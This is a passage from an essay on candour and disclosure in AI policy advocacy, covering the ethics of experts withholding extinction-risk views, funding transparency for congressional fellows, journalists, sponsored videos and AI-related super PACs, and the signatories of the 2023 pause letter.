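Decisions about regulating AI bind everyone. A halt would apply to people who would rather take the risk and have the benefits sooner, and a decision not to regulate exposes everybody to whatever danger there is. John Rawls argued that citizens have a weighty interest in political autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains this as being able to understand and freely endorse the justification for the constraints they live under. Some critics deny that the interest is so weighty. Even if it is, it can't entitle citizens to know the private thoughts of everyone with a view about a law. It gives them a much better claim to know the thinking of the people who draft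 the law or advise those who vote on it.

Hiding an assessment can do harm whether the assessment is right or wrong. Suppose advisers privately fear extinction but talk to ministers only about terrorism. If their fear is justified, the government will prepare for the wrong danger. If it isn't, critics can't correct it because they never hear it, just as the managing group's critics never hear the estimate behind its campaign. A defender could reply that the public can still hear the argument for extinction risk from groups like MIRI, which make it loudly. That is true, but people also judge a warning by how many informed people share it, and they can't do this accurately if many of those people keep quiet.

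Nobody authorises stewards to withhold information, but nobody authorises campaigners to speak either. A private citizen needs no mandate to publish her opinions or keep them to herself. Stewards go further and decide for other people what they are ready to hear. A doctor may also withhold information, but the patient chose the doctor and can ask for the whole truth. Governments withhold documents too, but freedom of information laws set out the acceptable grounds, such as privacy, trade secrets or defence, and the documents sometimes come out later. An AI policy group that withholds its assessment has usually agreed this only with its staff and perhaps its donors.

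### Would silence survive being known?

The publicity test can be used to check such practices without requiring people to disclose everything. In 1795 Immanuel Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", a maxim being the rule that someone acts on. The test is hypothetical, so an official can pass it without announcing anything. A rule that passes may still be wrong for some other reason.

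One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. The large state couldn't admit its plan, because small states would unite against it, and Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust. However, a state so powerful that nobody would interfere could safely announce the same plan. And police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would catch nobody, though there is nothing unjust about the raid.

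The philosopher David Luban suggested a repair, in which a plan's failure once people knew about it counts against the plan only if they would have at least partly good moral grounds for the reactions that made it fail. The mafia have no such grounds for hiding, but the union leader would have them for leaving the managing group's campaign, because it would trade away the protections she joined it to get.

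This repair gives the adviser who talks only about terrorism a better defence than she first appears to have. She could say that the senator would dismiss her real fear because it sounds like science fiction, and that this would be mere prejudice. Bostrom describes a similar problem, where serious researchers avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because they don't want to look like crackpots themselves. But the senator might also have a good reason to react. He may want to know whether her terrorism bill is a step towards a halt that he opposes, and he can't weigh this if she has decided in advance that his objections are prejudices.

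Rawls applied publicity to principles of justice. He thought their success should not depend on some citizens being ignorant of them or unaware that others know them. Everyone should know the rules, know that others know them, and so on. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) traces the wider idea that moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement from Rawls back through Kurt Baier to Kant.

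Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in 1874. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce, and he concluded that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. A few justified lies might do good, but if everyone knew that such lies were legitimate, people would become less reluctant to lie in general. Bernard Williams attacked this as "Government House utilitarianism", comparing those who follow it to colonial governors who hide their principles from the people they rule. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept that secrecy sometimes makes an act right. Whether a possible catastrophe is such a case is a general question about high stakes. But Sidgwick's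 point about lies also counts against habitual understatement. An adviser who understates her fears relies on senators assuming that people who sound moderate are moderate, and they would soon stop assuming it if the practice became widely known.

A policy of silence could pass the test far too easily if people only had to endorse it in general terms. Most people would accept that "groups should sometimes hold back information when releasing it would do serious harm", and nearly any silence fits that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of courts that aim at peace but let people think the goal is justice, because people then accept verdicts more readily. The courts could hardly announce this, but they could announce a vaguer rule that one may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when this best serves the real goal. More general rules pass the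 test more easily, and Kant never said how general a rule should be.

A better guide is the "Glomar response" that US agencies sometimes give to requests for documents. The agency refuses even to confirm that a document exists, because confirming it would give away the secret. This can pass the publicity test if the public has been able to debate the acceptable grounds for refusal and procedures exist to check that officials stick to them. Citizens then know that the agency hides things and on what grounds, even though they don't know what it is hiding in a particular case.

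Some silences in AI policy meet a similar standard. A group can announce that it doesn't publish instructions for misusing AI, or that it doesn't repeat what officials say in private, and both practices will work as well as before. MIRI similarly tells readers in its review of 2024 that it is leaving out some work because it requires "discretion or timing". A think tank could even announce that it takes no position on extinction and that its staff disagree about it, and anyone who wanted to know more could ask them. But a think tank could not usefully announce that it keeps its estimate of the chance of extinction from lawmakers to avoid losing credibility with them, because lawmakers who read this would ask for the estimate.

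### The dispute over extinction risk

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, accused many people in AI safety of following this last policy. They said too many of the people they had talked to reasoned that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, should ideally stop, but that this was infeasible. By their account, these people thought that asking for a stop would make their feasible proposals look less serious, so they would be tactical in what they said while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the motive.

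Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company commits to safeguards as its models become more capable. They claimed that many safety people endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that, in a saner world, progress would stop. As a result, others told Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority and that most of the field thought there was an acceptable way to continue. One would expect this distortion if many experts kept quiet about their views. Leahy and Alfour made the same complaint about company leaders, who they said would admit in private that progress should stop but wouldn't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race.

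"Lying" is probably the wrong word. One commenter objected that people don't normally use it for someone who merely hides an opinion, and that "mislead" would have been fairer. The commenter also argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more feasible, as long as she isn't dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20. So backing a scaling policy as second best is fine. If Leahy and Alfour's description is accurate, the people they described seem to have gone further, because they avoided saying that it was second best.

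Alfour renewed the charge in February 2026, after designing ControlAI's programme of briefing lawmakers. He said that before the programme began, many experts had warned him that politicians could not hear about extinction and had recommended "current issues" instead. He argued that for a decade the AI safety community had kept producing clever alternatives to telling people plainly about the danger. He included ControlAI in this criticism, as its earlier campaigns had included one on deepfakes. He now points to the lawmakers who have backed its campaign on superintelligence. Their support is evidence that it was always possible to raise the subject, at least in Britain, though it can't show what the experts privately believed. Alfour also says that each alternative looks defensible on its own and that the avoidance is visible only in the overall pattern. That makes the charge almost impossible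 for any single organisation to answer. He also has a stake in the dispute, since ControlAI competes for money with the groups he criticises.

MIRI made a similar claim in its 2024 strategy, saying that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but give "the watered-down version of the message" in public. MIRI, Soares, Leahy and Alfour all belong to the candid camp and rely on private conversations, so outsiders can't tell how common the practice is. Some support came from the other side in the discussion of Soares's post, where one participant described people who wish AI development would stop but end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. Another agreed that this was an easy mistake and admitted to having sometimes made it.

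MIRI's candour is partly strategic. It wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it thinks they will never do anything so drastic unless they understand why. It also thinks that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. It accepts that, in the short term, candour may lead some people to discount its views or stop inviting it. If it came to believe that understatement worked better, it would lose its strategic reasons for candour and have to rely on the simpler one that lawmakers should know what their advisers think.

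Soares's plea is more modest than its title suggests. He wants people to say in plain language what they think the key problem is, not to alarm their listeners as much as they can. He says they can do this politely, for example by telling a senator what they believe, offering to explain it, and suggesting that they meanwhile work together where their interests overlap.

One reply is that many people in AI policy are uncertain. A participant in the discussion, speaking from the perspective of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, said he could not honestly announce that AI development is "ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently argued that the Shah's regime should end, without knowing what would replace it. This is a good reason not to call for a halt, but a much weaker reason not to mention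 the risk, since a senator would surely want to know that his adviser thinks there is a one in four chance of catastrophe. Soares suspects that people get so caught up in arguing over 25 or 90 percent that they forget how alarming either figure would sound to an outsider. Another participant doubted that this happens much. Someone who thinks the chance is well below 1 percent may have no alarming view to disclose.

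Others might cite the limits of their expertise. A specialist in biological weapons may fear extinction only because she trusts colleagues who study AI, and she could reasonably keep to her own subject when a committee calls her as an expert on pathogens. She may also care more about pathogens. Soares bets that many people who focus on AI and biological weapons do so because they think the subject will be well received, but this is a guess about their motives. If a legislator asks the specialist what worries her most about AI, she can say extinction and explain that she is relying on other people's judgement. The legislator can then decide how much weight to give her answer.

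The last reply is that some people sincerely prefer modest steps. The dispute over SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, shows how hard it can be to tell such a preference from timidity. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. When the governor vetoed it, a friend who had helped write it concluded that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares noticed that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz talked about AI regulation as though AI were an ordinary industry. He thought they had learned this from the bill, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both views.

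One critic in the discussion thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it did much less than he wanted, and doubted that a stronger bill would have won over a single opponent. Soares recalls thinking that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. Someone who shares the critic's view can sincerely support a reporting bill. She misleads legislators only if she lets them think she expects the reports to be enough. To avoid this, she would have to tell them that she fears something much worse and regards the bill as a start. The bill might then lose some votes, including those of legislators who would have good reasons to oppose it once they knew what it was meant to lead to.

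## Disclosing who pays and what they want

An adviser could tell a senator exactly how likely she thinks a catastrophe is without mentioning who pays her salary. Advocates on both sides of the AI dispute depend on other people's money, which often passes through several organisations before it pays for anything the public sees. People who know only the last organisation may misjudge who is behind the message they are seeing.

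### Speaker, funder, aim and method

Disclosure covers four things. The speaker is the person or group whose message it is, who may not be the person on the screen. The funder is whoever paid for the message, including anyone who gave the speaker money for that purpose. The aim is what the speaker and funder hope to achieve. The method is how they made the message and got it to its audience, for example by buying advertisements or hiring a popular presenter.

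A group can disclose who funds it without disclosing what it wants, or the reverse. The managing group could print every donor's name on its leaflet about layoffs, and the union leader still wouldn't know that it wanted to halt superintelligence. An industry group could state that it opposes regulation while concealing which companies fund it.

A group can also obey disclosure laws without telling its audience what they need to know. These laws mostly cover things that officials can check, such as names, dates and sums, and a group can usually comply by entering these in a public database. Someone watching a thirty-second advertisement won't look there, and she doesn't need a list of everyone who gave $50. She needs to know, while she is watching, any fact about the speaker, funder, aim or method that would give her good reason to trust the message more or less.

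### What US rules require

A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, and its advertisements must say who paid for them. A 501(c)(4) group, or "social welfare" non-profit, may engage in politics without publicly naming its donors, but politics can't be its primary activity. People usually take this to mean that less than half of its spending can be political, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from.

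These non-profits can also run "issue" advertisements, which may praise a politician as long as they don't tell people how to vote. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group at the centre of the Public First network, ran one that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer points out that this doesn't necessarily count as political activity, although many viewers would surely take it as a recommendation.

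Paid lobbyists who contact federal officials generally have to register and name their clients. The Federal Trade Commission expects people to say clearly when someone has paid them to endorse a product. But its guidance is about commercial advertising and may not cover a video that promotes an opinion about AI.

These rules mainly cover speakers and funders. A super PAC has to report which candidate an advertisement supports or opposes, but not why it wants that candidate to win or lose.

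### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had "effectively created" in 2022, and spent nearly $3 million on the first group. Three senators who led work on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. This was legal, because a 1970 act lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government.

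Some critics thought the fellows would turn Congress's attention towards the risk of extinction and away from present harms such as biased systems. Others thought the fellows might favour leading AI companies, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide these connections. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

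Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even when Horizon's founders were still its consultants. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates this a little. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

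Later evidence partly supports the claim of diversity. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a programme can attract people who share its founder's concerns without screening for those concerns.

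*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a newsletter about the Politico report, overstates the secrecy when it describes Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. Horizon's website gave fellows' placements and at least some of their previous jobs, and a senator's office can hardly host a fellow without knowing that somebody else pays the salary. However, Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from it. The answers would have been informative, since the Washington Examiner found that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant.

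The funder's reply also doesn't fully answer Skaggs. If Horizon chose and placed its fellows independently, that is a good reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy controlled them, but it doesn't justify leaving other legislators and the public unaware of where the fellows came from. Senator Jim Banks, for example, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

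Politico's article contains a clearer example of deliberate secrecy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about forty congressional staffers of both parties. He asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the document wasn't final. That is a normal reason not to publish a draft, but it is weaker once forty staffers have read it. The staffers knew who was promoting the plan and what he wanted, but companies that might need a licence had no chance to object.

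### Journalists whose salaries come from donors

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms and pays them. Tarbell's donors included the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned as one of OpenAI's critics. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI complained privately and NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

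Tarbell had disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor and that it had received between $100,000 and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. But NBC's readers had no reason to look up a fellowship they hadn't heard of. They needed this information in the article, and one sentence was enough to provide it.

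Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, who would not discuss them on the record, told Tani that the fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also said it is not involved in coverage decisions. One media executive thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy instead of examining itself.

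These replies answer the suspicion that donors dictate stories well, but they are weaker on the choice of subject. A donor who pays for more reporters on AI will probably get more reporting on AI, even if nobody tells the reporters what to write. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs.

It is harder to say whether the money also changes the slant of the coverage. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not compare them with other reporters' articles on the same subject, and its list of worrying topics includes deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which almost anyone covering AI would write about. Tani says that some of the fellows' stories have been positive about AI or critical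 of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological view of the subject. He discloses that his employer, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

News organisations also have business ties to AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article about the people warning of catastrophe included a nine-word note that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. A newsroom could add a similar note to every article on AI by a Tarbell fellow, whether or not the article mentions one of the donors.

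### Sponsored videos

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another creator to collaborate on received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. ControlAI was paying for credibility as well as distribution, because SciShow's viewers already trust its presenters to explain science fairly, and some of that trust carries over to a sponsored subject.

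ControlAI speaks openly about these partnerships, so the sponsorship was no secret by the time The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on it in April 2026. But viewers may not have known about it when they watched. The newspaper identifies the sponsor but doesn't describe any label or spoken notice in the videos, and an interview months later couldn't have informed someone who watched on the day of release.

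Even a clear disclosure such as "sponsored by ControlAI" tells viewers who paid but not what the funder wants, and a viewer might take ControlAI for a company selling security software. A few more words could explain that the group campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

Viewers may also mistake a sponsor's views for the presenter's. Hank Green, who did the paid post for SciShow, told the newspaper that he wants to expose his viewers to a variety of views, and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A presenter can fairly explain a view he doubts, but any viewers who thought Green shared his sponsor's fears were relying on a judgement he hadn't made. He has also published unsponsored interviews with people on different sides, which helps viewers who see them.

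Other creators have a longer relationship with their funders. The Future of Life Institute has paid for thirty projects to make content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, supports experienced creators on condition that 60 percent of what they make during it deals with AI's effects on society, such as automation or catastrophe. Even if the creators choose every word themselves and none of the videos is an advertisement in the usual sense, followers who see a creator suddenly take up AI would probably like to know about the 60 percent requirement. A notice on the creator's profile for those eight weeks would be enough. An AI company that paid creators to spend two months on medical breakthroughs would owe their followers the same notice.

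### From an election advertisement to its donors

On 22 April 2026, the super PAC Jobs and Democracy PAC paid for an online advertisement about Brian Poindexter, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in Ohio's seventh district. It reported to the FEC that it had spent $18,000 on producing the advertisement and $57,720 on placing it online (Jobs and Democracy PAC, 2026). The group's committees have supported Poindexter and other candidates, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*.

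Under the federal rules, the advertisement's "paid for by" line should have named Jobs and Democracy PAC. Few viewers would guess from the name that it had anything to do with AI. Someone who looked it up would find that it belongs to a network of three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First works with both. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) compiles their filings, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) covers the Republican branch.

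| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September 2026 | From Public First Action | From Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million |
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | – |

The three super PACs raised about $29.7 million, counting transfers between them only once. Public First Action gave $24.3 million of this, or 82 percent. Because Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group, public filings do not show where it got that money.

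Most of Public First's own money is easy to trace. According to Transformer, people at Anthropic gave over $3.1 million in total, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Much of this can't have paid for the Poindexter advertisement, though, because Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy in June. Public First (2026) reported receipts of $4.91 million by the end of June and the same total three months later, so hardly any new money came in by this traceable route as the general election approached.

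Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts. It barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, but many people assumed that Anthropic had paid for the advertisement, or something similar. When Anthropic (2026) announced that gift in February, it said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. Bloomberg Government's headline that day was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the group disclosed the restriction until April, when Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic stated the restriction plainly when it announced the second gift in July.

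Transformer thinks the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because a group with Anthropic behind it looked like a match for its richer opponent. Leaving the headlines uncorrected was enough for this to happen, and neither organisation had to say anything false. The headlines stood for two months, while politicians and other donors judged the group's strength by mistaken reports about its money.

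If the group kept to the restriction, the $24.3 million must have come from other donors. In April, when the sum was $5.5 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* used the same reasoning to show that unnamed people were paying for election advertising. Public First Action declined to name them, as a matter of general policy. The article notes the irony that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. It concedes that openness about AI models and openness about donors serve different purposes, but both let outsiders check what an organisation is doing.

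Anthropic's gifts may still have helped the electoral work indirectly. Money for public education can pay for staff and research that other donors would otherwise have to cover. Because a 501(c)(4) group must keep politics below about half of its spending, $40 million spent on education also raises the amount it can legally spend on politics.

Public First said it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms, NDTV Profit reported, but the super PACs declared about $26 million in independent spending in their filings. The rest may include spending on issue advertisements like the one about Gottheimer, or on state races. If Anthropic's money paid for such advertisements, its statement about elections could be legally correct and still mislead many people.

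Even Anthropic's share of the total is uncertain. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million, and Anthropic had given it $20 million by then. Anthropic's share was therefore at most a quarter. Anthropic gave again in July, and how far this raised its share depends on what other donors gave after June, which a published list of donors would show.

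### The industry's named donors and its "grassroots" supporters

Advertisements from the other side are easier to trace. Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, and it passes money to Think Big, which targets Democrats, and American Mission, which targets Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that each had received $20 million by November. A voter who looked up either one would find Leading the Future, and then a short list of donors. By the end of March, Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each. Together they gave nearly all of the $75.5 million it had raised by then, according to Transformer. Koltai puts the later total at $125 million, the sum the group had claimed to have raised in the spring, but Citation Needed still listed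 about $75 million after mid-October.

Leading the Future has been more open than its main rival about who funds its super PACs, but this openness has limits. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the midterms. Anthropic's employees also give personally, though Anthropic supports Public First Action under its own name as well. Perplexity, an AI company that can't contribute to federal elections because it holds government contracts, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. Late in the campaign, the network added another super PAC, Building the Future, which promotes data centres. Citation Needed's tracker showed that Building the Future had spent $2.5 million but had not yet reported any income, presumably because its first list of donors wasn't due.

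Leading the Future is less open about its aim. It says it wants a "federal standard" for AI, but according to Transformer, it and its affiliates have never specified what the standard should contain, and they have supported efforts to overturn state laws without a federal standard to replace them. Public First Action, a rival, interprets this as opposition to any regulation. Leading the Future could easily show whether that is right by publishing the rules it would accept.

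The network also has its own 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors. Leading the Future gave it $500,000 in 2025. Build American AI claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, a word that suggests ordinary people organising themselves. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or about a dollar per name. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

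That goes too far, since many real people seem to have signed. But a senator would reasonably give less weight to half a million people who answered an advertisement than to half a million who had organised unprompted, and calling the support "grassroots" hides the difference. Some supporters may also have misunderstood the aim. One advertisement said that "Congress must act now" and another asked for support for a national standard, which could attract people who want strict rules. But the letter the group supplied for them to send to legislators said "let's clear away unnecessary regulations".

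Public First Action also describes itself misleadingly. It presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but its only publicly disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was worth $380 billion at the time.

### What happens when people know the donors

Naming donors had consequences for Leading the Future. The network spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Bores lost, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reported. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group and said he wouldn't give again. Brockman's colleagues could object only because they knew what he had paid for, and nobody can put similar pressure on Public First Action's donors because they are anonymous.

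The attention may also have affected where the money went. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. But a lobby may also prefer safe seats because their winners are almost certain to be in Congress and may remember who helped them.

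None of this shows that voters discount an advertisement once they know who paid for it. Bores lost even though his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, and too many other factors affect a single race to isolate the effect of naming a donor. Disclosure had its clearest effect on the donors. Unfortunately, a group that sees its rival lose $25 million through openness has a reason to avoid being open itself.

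Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules to make political money easier to follow, but it doesn't think they would be enough. It counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and argues that such sums drown out everyone else. Naming every donor would make this inequality easier to see, but a few rich people would still have far more influence than other citizens.

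### Donors' privacy

Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. In 1958 the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, after members whose names had become public had lost jobs and been threatened. People involved in the dispute about AI also face some danger. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An employee of an AI company who funds a campaign to restrict the company could also reasonably worry about her career.

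But donors can't claim protection from every reaction they would dislike. David Luban's revision of the publicity test is useful here because it depends on whether people would have moral grounds for their reaction to disclosure. A man who throws a firebomb has no such grounds, but OpenAI's employees had good reason to complain to their president about how he was trying to shape the law on their work.

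Protecting small donors is also easier than solving the problem of large anonymous ones. US law currently gets this almost backwards. Public First's filings name a person who gave $150, while donors who supplied millions through Public First Action remain unknown. A fairer system would keep small donors anonymous and name anyone whose gift was large enough to change what the group could do. If a large donor faced a specific threat, the group could withhold the name but still publish the size of the gift, the industry the money came from and any conditions attached. Tarbell already reports some of its donations as ranges.

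Several donors with something to lose have still given openly. An employee of Meta, which backs super PACs on the other side, gave $50,000 under his own name to each of two super PACs in the Public First network. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher in Berkeley, openly gave Public First $500,000 but told Transformer that passing anonymous money through a non-profit "seems pretty standard". He is right that it's common in Washington, which explains why Public First might need to do it to compete, but voters still don't learn who is trying to influence them.

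### Judging the argument without the funder

You can't refute an argument by identifying its funder. OpenAI objected to who had paid the reporter of the NBC story but, according to Tani, did not object to the reporting. Crosson accused the company of trying to discredit the story "instead of addressing the factual findings". If the legal threats were real, the Future of Life Institute's funding of the fellowship doesn't change that.

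This objection is a good one against people who cite a list of donors instead of answering the argument, but it doesn't justify withholding the list. People can judge an argument on its merits only when they have all of it and can check it, and much persuasion about AI doesn't meet those conditions. Koltai found that the networks' election advertisements often don't mention AI, so voters have no argument about AI to assess. A viewer of a science programme trusts the presenter to have read the research. A senator who asks a fellow to suggest three experts won't know about the ten the fellow left out.

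Knowing who funds a speaker can help listeners decide what else to look for. The 10 percent median in the AI Impacts survey is the same whether a safety group or an investor quotes it. But someone who hears only that figure depends on the speaker to mention that about nine in ten of the invited researchers did not reply, so it helps to know whether the speaker's funders would prefer that she leave this out.

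## What signing or making a public statement commits a speaker to

Knowing who paid for a warning about AI doesn't tell a listener whether the speaker is sincere, meaning that she believes what she asserts. Sincerity is fairly simple to judge when one person speaks for herself, but harder when thousands of people sign a text that somebody else wrote.

### What sincerity does not require

Suppose the head of an AI company tells a committee of legislators that systems like hers could cause a catastrophe, and she believes it. If she is wrong about the danger, her statement is inaccurate but still sincere. It is also sincere if she hopes the committee will respond with rules that her smaller rivals can't afford to follow. She can also leave out most of her reasons, but she misleads the committee if the omissions give it a false idea of what she thinks.

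In disputes about AI, people often treat proof of one failing as proof of another. Evidence that an executive would profit from proposed rules doesn't show that she is lying about the need for them, and she could be sincere but wrong. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams treated sincerity and accuracy as separate virtues, and he thought accuracy included making an effort to find out what is true. A campaigner who repeats a frightening statistic without checking it may sincerely believe it and still lack the virtue of accuracy.

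### The pause letter and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key companies, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, AI laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that its staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that the other signatories first heard of it when they were asked to sign.

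The institute approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publication, and others could add their names on its website. Then someone shared the letter on social media too early, and pranksters signed it under other people's names. The false signatories included Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The institute had told Vice that it verified every signatory "through direct communication". Altman's name was especially misleading because it made him seem to be calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Pirate Wires that Altman's signature and one from Bill Gates were fake.

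After that, the institute held back new names until it had checked them, but it publicly assured readers only that the names at the top of the list were genuine. In the online discussion *FLI open letter*, someone who had helped to run an earlier petition recalled that he or a colleague had read each name before adding it. This takes longer, but a letter needs at least that much care when its main evidence is its list of signatories. The total is also uncertain. One study reported over 50,000 signatories within two months, while the institute's page now shows 31,810.

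That study is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), in which two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. From 143 emails they received 37 contributions, and they interviewed 21 people. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and they admit that the sample is small and biased. People with reservations may have been especially willing to talk. They also often write "almost none" or "a large majority" without giving numbers.

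Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

Some people signed the letter for reasons other than fear of extinction. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted regulators to act. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave cautious companies some justification for their caution. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear extinction and was willing to do a lot to persuade even one more person to take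 the risk seriously.

### What a signature asserts

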